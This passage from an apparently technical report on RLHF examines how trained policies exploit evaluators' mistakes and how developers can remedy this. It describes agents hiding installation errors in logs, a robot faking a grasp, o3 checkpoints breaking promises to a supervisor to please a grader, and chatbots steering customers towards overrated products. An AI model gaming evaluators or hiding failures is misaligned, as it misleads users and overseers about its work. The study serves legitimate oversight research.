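Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

R₁ is how often the model uses a feature when it believes the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, and R₂ is how often it does so when it believes their preferences are reversed. Using logits instead of percentages keeps the measure from levelling off when a model uses the feature nearly always or nearly never.

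The researchers first checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. An earlier version, which described only one party's preferences, had failed because a model that learned that the grader liked a certain style often inferred that everyone else liked it too.

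They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or leadership rose during the run. Its behaviour changed relatively little in comparisons that didn't involve the grader.

Another task made the model choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 on the scale of Δ.

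The two o3 versions differed in how strongly their beliefs about the grader affected what they did. They mentioned what a grader might want about equally often, in 30% to 32% of transcripts on tests designed to provoke reasoning about graders. Someone who only counted these mentions in the models' stated reasoning would have missed the difference.

Looking inside the model may help. Wen and colleagues tried to detect their models' wrong answers with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, but it did little better than guessing. Højmark and colleagues report more success with a different target. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's stated reasoning mentioned one. This is still far from detecting which answers will mislead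 a person.

The o3 results come from unfinished versions of one model on a narrow range of tasks, and the researchers don't claim that the results hold elsewhere. No human evaluator took part, so the experiments measure neither approval nor overestimation. The reference was the same model with the opposite belief. A developer could use a similar comparison for human feedback by giving one copy of a model documents saying that raters prefer confident answers, and another copy documents saying that they prefer answers that admit doubt. If the two copies' answers to the same questions differed much in confidence, the model would be adjusting its answers to what it thought raters wanted.

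Models also sometimes recognise such experiments. In one transcript that the researchers selected, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it thought graders would reward it. Developers who test with human evaluators should therefore make the tasks look like ordinary use, and compare the results with a sample of real conversations that informed evaluators have checked.

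## Choosing a remedy from what the comparison shows

A developer who finds that people's mistakes favour the trained policy has to change the training. KL penalties, ensembles and regularising towards a base policy all limit how far a policy can exploit the feedback, but they don't make the feedback less misleading. To improve the feedback, the developer needs to know which of the evaluator's errors has changed, and why.

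### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

The developer should respond to deceptive inflation by giving evaluators the evidence they lack, and to overjustification by making the work easier to prove or giving evaluators a good reason to trust the policy without proof. If underestimation fell only because the policy stopped succeeding, as with the agent that skipped NumPy, the developer should address the deceptive inflation instead.

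Making evaluators more suspicious of silent logs isn't enough. When the CUDA installation will probably fail, suspicious evaluators also mark down the agent that rightly stops after installing the drivers, so overjustification replaces deceptive inflation. If evaluators are more trusting, the NumPy agent stops producing long logs, but it also skips the installation.

Both problems disappear if the log also records every command the agent ran. A CUDA command with no success message after it must have failed, and a log without a CUDA command shows that the agent stopped. In the NumPy example, an installation command with no error after it must have succeeded. The evaluator then values every log correctly, however suspicious or trusting they were at first, and RLHF selects the best policy in both examples. The record has to come from software that the agent can't edit, or the agent could learn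 to hide the commands too.

Reducing the loss that proof causes the user helps, even if some loss remains. If the NumPy agent could replace its verbose log with a short confirmation that caused the user a loss of 0.1 instead of 1, a doubtful evaluator would still get proof, but the average loss would fall from 0.5 to 0.05.

### Showing evaluators more

Emmons suggested to Filan that developers build tools for checking what an agent did on a computer or on the internet. Such tools take developers time to build and evaluators time to use, but he thought one could measure whether the agent's behaviour improved enough to justify that time.

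More information corrects the evaluator's errors only if it is relevant to the reward. When CUDA installs successfully, the return is 11 whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so telling the evaluator which command the agent used doesn't change their rating. When the installation fails, the same fact changes the rating a great deal. Before building a tool, a developer could show evaluators some outputs they had misjudged and find out which missing facts would have changed their ratings.

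Lang and colleagues suggest that evaluators could also question the policy itself, but this requires finding out what the model believes and translating it into human terms, which they describe as an unsolved problem. Standard RLHF also gives an agent little reason to act on what people tell it. Filan suggested that such an agent might ask which outcome someone prefers, ignore the answer and take the easiest option that looks right, and Emmons broadly agreed.

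Thorough checks are usually too expensive for every output, so a developer might ask experts to check a random sample. Simply pooling their ratings with everyone else's can require a surprisingly large sample. Suppose experts give the true value for a share q of the outputs and the reward model learns the average rating. Training then maximises

qJ + (1 − q)J_obs.

With an even chance of success, the error-hiding agent looks 1 point better than the optimal agent to ordinary evaluators but is actually 0.5 points worse. If experts check a fraction q of the outputs, the optimal agent scores higher only when 0.5q > 1 − q, so experts must check more than two-thirds of them. It would be better to have experts check the silent logs, where ordinary evaluators make their mistakes, or to give expert ratings more weight in training.

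Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a fixed budget between cheap and expensive labels. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to classify answers as right or wrong, first on cheap labels from a much smaller model and then on correct ones. They used made-up prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a cheap one, and expect real expert labels to cost far more. The table shows the best mixture at each budget, averaged over three sets of questions.

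| Budget | Share of labels that are cheap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

A very small budget covers too few correct labels to teach the model anything, so it is better spent on cheap ones. Cheap labels aren't worth buying on a large budget, but mixing the two kinds helps on budgets in between. At $257, the best mixture is roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 correct ones, with about half the money spent on each kind.

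Stronger models needed fewer correct labels. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy on a set of exam questions after fine-tuning on ten of them, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. A capable model may already be able to produce the correct answers and need only a few examples to learn that people want them. However, Mallen and Belrose note that GPT-4o mini's earlier training may have made this test unusually easy.

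They also tried training the model on the cheap labels first, then paying for correct labels only where its predictions were least certain. This cost $257 and raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a difference small enough to be noise. The method may work less well against deceptive inflation. If evaluators confidently approve of a certain kind of fabrication, a model trained on their labels will predict approval with high confidence, so none of those cases will go to an expert.

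The experiment didn't include a policy learning to exploit mistakes in the cheap labels, which is the hardest part of the problem. It supports the general idea of combining two kinds of feedback, but developers can't use it to choose the proportions.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If evaluators can't see more, the developer can try to interpret their feedback better. Emmons gave Filan the example of someone whose screen swaps red and blue. They say they prefer blue, and standard RLHF treats that as their true preference. A learning algorithm that accounted for the swap would infer that they prefer red.

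The same reasoning could help with the robot that holds its hand in front of an object. If a learner had the information that the evaluator was only 70% sure the grasp was real when valuing the image at 7, and that a miss is worth 0, it would calculate that a real grasp is worth 7/0.7 = 10. It would then train the robot to grasp the object.

Theorem 5.2 in Lang and colleagues' paper shows how much such a learner can find out from unlimited comparisons. Write the true returns of all trajectories as a list, G. Let B be a table with a row for each thing the evaluator might see and a column for each trajectory, containing the probabilities b(τ | o). Multiplying B by G gives the value the evaluator puts on each observation. Let Γ be the table that turns a list of rewards for individual states into returns, by adding up the rewards along each trajectory. Another list of returns, G̃, predicts exactly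 the same choices as G if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ.

Here c is any constant. The kernel of B, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under each of the evaluator's beliefs and so leaves their feedback the same. The image of Γ, im Γ, contains every list of returns that some set of state rewards could produce. The learner can't detect changes that lie in the overlap between the two, which the paper calls the ambiguity. If the overlap contains only zero, the comparisons identify the best policy.

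The NumPy example has no ambiguity. State rewards add up, so the learner can work out from unambiguous logs that skipping NumPy is worth 0 (again leaving out Python's value). If the evaluator has a trust of 0.1 and values the silent log at 0.5, a quiet success must be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5.

The CUDA example does have ambiguity, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely and values the success at 11. The feedback would be the same whether both cases were worth 11, or a success using the command that logs errors were worth 1 and a success using the command that hides them were worth 21. A learner that settled on the second set of values would hide errors. The learner therefore needs information about which command the agent used in a successful installation, even though this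 was useless to the evaluator.

Emmons explained that the learner needs feedback on sufficiently varied mixtures of outcomes. If the evaluator is equally suspicious of every silent log, for instance, the learner can't tell how bad a hidden failure is. But suppose the evaluator's suspicion is 0.5 when the log shows only the drivers and 0.4 when it is empty. With r = 1, the evaluator values these logs at −2 and −2.4, a difference of 0.4. The learner can tell from visible failures with and without the drivers that the drivers are worth 1, so the extra 0.1 of suspicion must account for the missing 0.6. A hidden failure is therefore 6 points worse than stopping.

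### What happened when the learner knew the beliefs

Lang and colleagues repeated their four training runs with a learner given the evaluator's exact beliefs. The table compares this learner with standard RLHF.

| Setting | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware learner | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA: p = 0.5, suspicion 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | 3 → 3 | 4.5 → 4.5 |
| CUDA: p = 0.1, suspicion 0.9 | Tries and logs errors | Stops after drivers | −2.5 → 1 | −2.5 → −4.4 |
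| NumPy: p = 0.5, trust 0.9 | Skips NumPy | Uses default log | 0 → 2 | 4.5 → 1.75 |
| NumPy: p = 0.5, trust 0.1 | Uses verbose log | Uses default log | 1.5 → 2 | 1.5 → −0.25 |

The belief-aware learner found the optimal policy in three of the four settings. The paper attributes the CUDA success to luck, because the ambiguity remained and the learner could equally have settled on returns that led to a bad policy. So only the two NumPy runs are good evidence for the method, and both use a toy environment and a simulated evaluator.

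The apparent value fell in all three cases where the method succeeded. The method stops the policy from exploiting the evaluator's mistakes but does not correct them, so a developer who judged the method by approval would reject it whenever it worked.

### When the assumed beliefs are wrong

No developer will know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Theorem 5.4 limits the damage when there is no ambiguity and the assumed table of beliefs differs from B by at most a small amount ρ. If the learner chooses the returns G̃ that fit the feedback best under the assumed beliefs, then

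‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q,

where the double bars measure the overall size of a list. The factor Q depends on B and is large if very different returns would lead to almost the same feedback. Small errors about beliefs therefore cause only small errors about returns, but how small they have to be depends on the evaluator.

In the NumPy example, the effect of a wrong assumption about trust depends on the evaluator. The default log beats the verbose one only if the learner values a quiet success at more than 4. The doubtful evaluator's real trust is 0.1. A developer who assumed 0.2 would infer a value of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and train the agent to use verbose logging again, as would a developer who assumed anything else above 0.125. With the trusting evaluator, who values the silent log at 4.5, no assumption leads to this mistake, because trust can't exceed 1 and so the inferred value can't fall below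 4.5.

Specifying an evaluator's beliefs for a real task is much harder than guessing one number, because the table B must contain a probability for every trajectory given every observation, and different people would need different tables. Even if the evaluator were perfectly rational, the developer would have to know which policies the evaluator expected to see. Learning the beliefs from the same feedback is risky, since an evaluator who approves of the faked grasp could think it is real or could just like seeing a hand in front of an object. People also don't form beliefs about everything that happens in a complex environment.

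Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from this last point. They assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether the robot grasped the object, and value a trajectory by adding up its features, weighted by how much they care about each one. A belief is then a list of how strongly the person thinks each feature is present. This also covers people who see everything but can't judge it, such as someone who reads a proof but can't tell whether it is correct.

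Suppose the features are "the object is grasped" and "the hand is near the object", and the hand is near the object in two clips. An evaluator who is 70% sure of a grasp in the first clip values it at 7, and an evaluator who is 20% sure of a grasp in the second values it at 2. If a grasp is worth g and nearness is worth n, then 0.7g + n = 7 and 0.2g + n = 2, so g = 10 and n = 0. One clip would give only one equation, which is not enough to find both g and n.

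A developer doesn't know exactly which features people use, but Lang and Forré show that a richer set of features is enough, provided a linear formula can recover the human ones from it in a way that also matches what people believe about each observation. The feedback must still be varied enough to determine the value of everything in the richer set. Lang and Forré propose looking for such features inside large pretrained models, because researchers have found linear maps from these models' internal activations to concepts that people understand. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper is purely theoretical.

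### Asking again once the consequences are known

Evaluators who misjudge advice because they can't predict its results may judge it well after seeing those results. This can help with both failures. A user who tries to run a program on the graphics card will discover a hidden CUDA failure, and a user whose program loads NumPy doesn't need a long log to know that NumPy is installed.

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and letting people suffer bad ones to get training data is hard to justify. Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences instead. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model played a customer who talked to a shopping chatbot and then chose one of three products or none. The same model simulated what the customer found out after buying, such as whether the television had 8K resolution, and then picked the better of two such experiences. They collected 10,000 of these comparisons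 for training in each of three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on courses.

They measured true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, utility was the lowest price that would have met the requirement divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,200 would have been enough scored 0.8. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot trained with reinforcement learning in the shopping setting, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1.

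| Feedback used in training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own 7B model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Simulated hindsight turned a large loss into a modest gain, but again lowered approval. In the study with 200 people, which used a different model, only the hindsight-trained chatbot's immediate ratings correlated with true utility, so hindsight had made approval a better guide to whether the advice was good.

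The last row of the table gives some evidence about what happens when the simulation is wrong. The small model predicted outcomes less accurately, but the chatbot trained with it did almost as well. According to the paper, this is because the simulator doesn't see the conversation. If the chatbot persuades a customer that a television has 8K resolution, the claim doesn't affect the simulator's predictions, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying.

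This explanation works well for random errors. If the simulator reports the wrong outcome 20% of the time, a suitable product worth 1 appears to be worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and an unsuitable one worth −1 appears to be worth −0.6. The gap between them is smaller, but the suitable product still scores higher.

Systematic errors are more dangerous, because the chatbot still influences what the customer buys. Suppose the simulator doesn't account for one brand breaking after a year, so it values that brand at 0.9 when it is really worth −0.5. It correctly values a reliable brand at 0.7. Training will favour a chatbot that recommends the brand that breaks, which it can do without saying anything false. The simulator has become another proxy, and with enough optimisation the chatbot can learn to steer customers towards decisions the simulator overrates.

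Hindsight also has to reach far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if evaluators see the next N steps, leaving out everything later changes the difference in value between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward)/(1 − γ).

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 3.1 with 10 steps and under 0.05 with 50. If people care more about the distant future, so that γ is 0.99, the limit with 50 steps is still about 60. The experiments involved a single purchase with an easily checked result, and the researchers acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

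### Repeating the comparison after the change

Once the developer has changed the feedback and retrained the policy, they should repeat the comparison on new tasks. If the remedy gave evaluators more evidence, both the evidence and the policy are now different. To separate their effects, evaluators should rate the old and new policies with the old and new evidence. In the CUDA example with an even chance of success, adding the commands to the log would give these apparent values:

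| | True value | Old log | Log with commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Retrained agent, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The top row shows that the new evidence removes the overestimation of the old agent, and the right-hand column shows that training on that evidence favours the better agent. But users who see only the old log would still prefer the agent that hides errors. If the developer released the retrained agent to them, their approval would fall from 4.5 to 3.5 even though the agent had improved.

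The developer should look at true value first. If overestimation has fallen but true value hasn't risen, the policy's failures may have become easier to see without becoming less frequent. If true value has fallen along with underestimation, the remedy may have replaced deceptive inflation with overjustification, and the developer should look for a way to give evaluators evidence that reduces true value less. After belief-aware training, evaluators may underrate the policy more than before, which isn't a problem if true value has gone up.

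The source of true value needs to be independent of the new training. If the developer now trains the policy on experts' ratings or simulated outcomes, the policy may learn to exploit mistakes in those too, and checking it against the same experts or simulator would not reveal this. The developer should keep some checks out of training, such as tests the policy has never faced or real-world outcomes.

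The developer may also need to replace the reference policy. If the retrained policy now performs better than the reference, a comparison that finds no over-optimisation is weak evidence that there is none. The developer then needs a stronger reference, such as expert corrections of the retrained policy's outputs.
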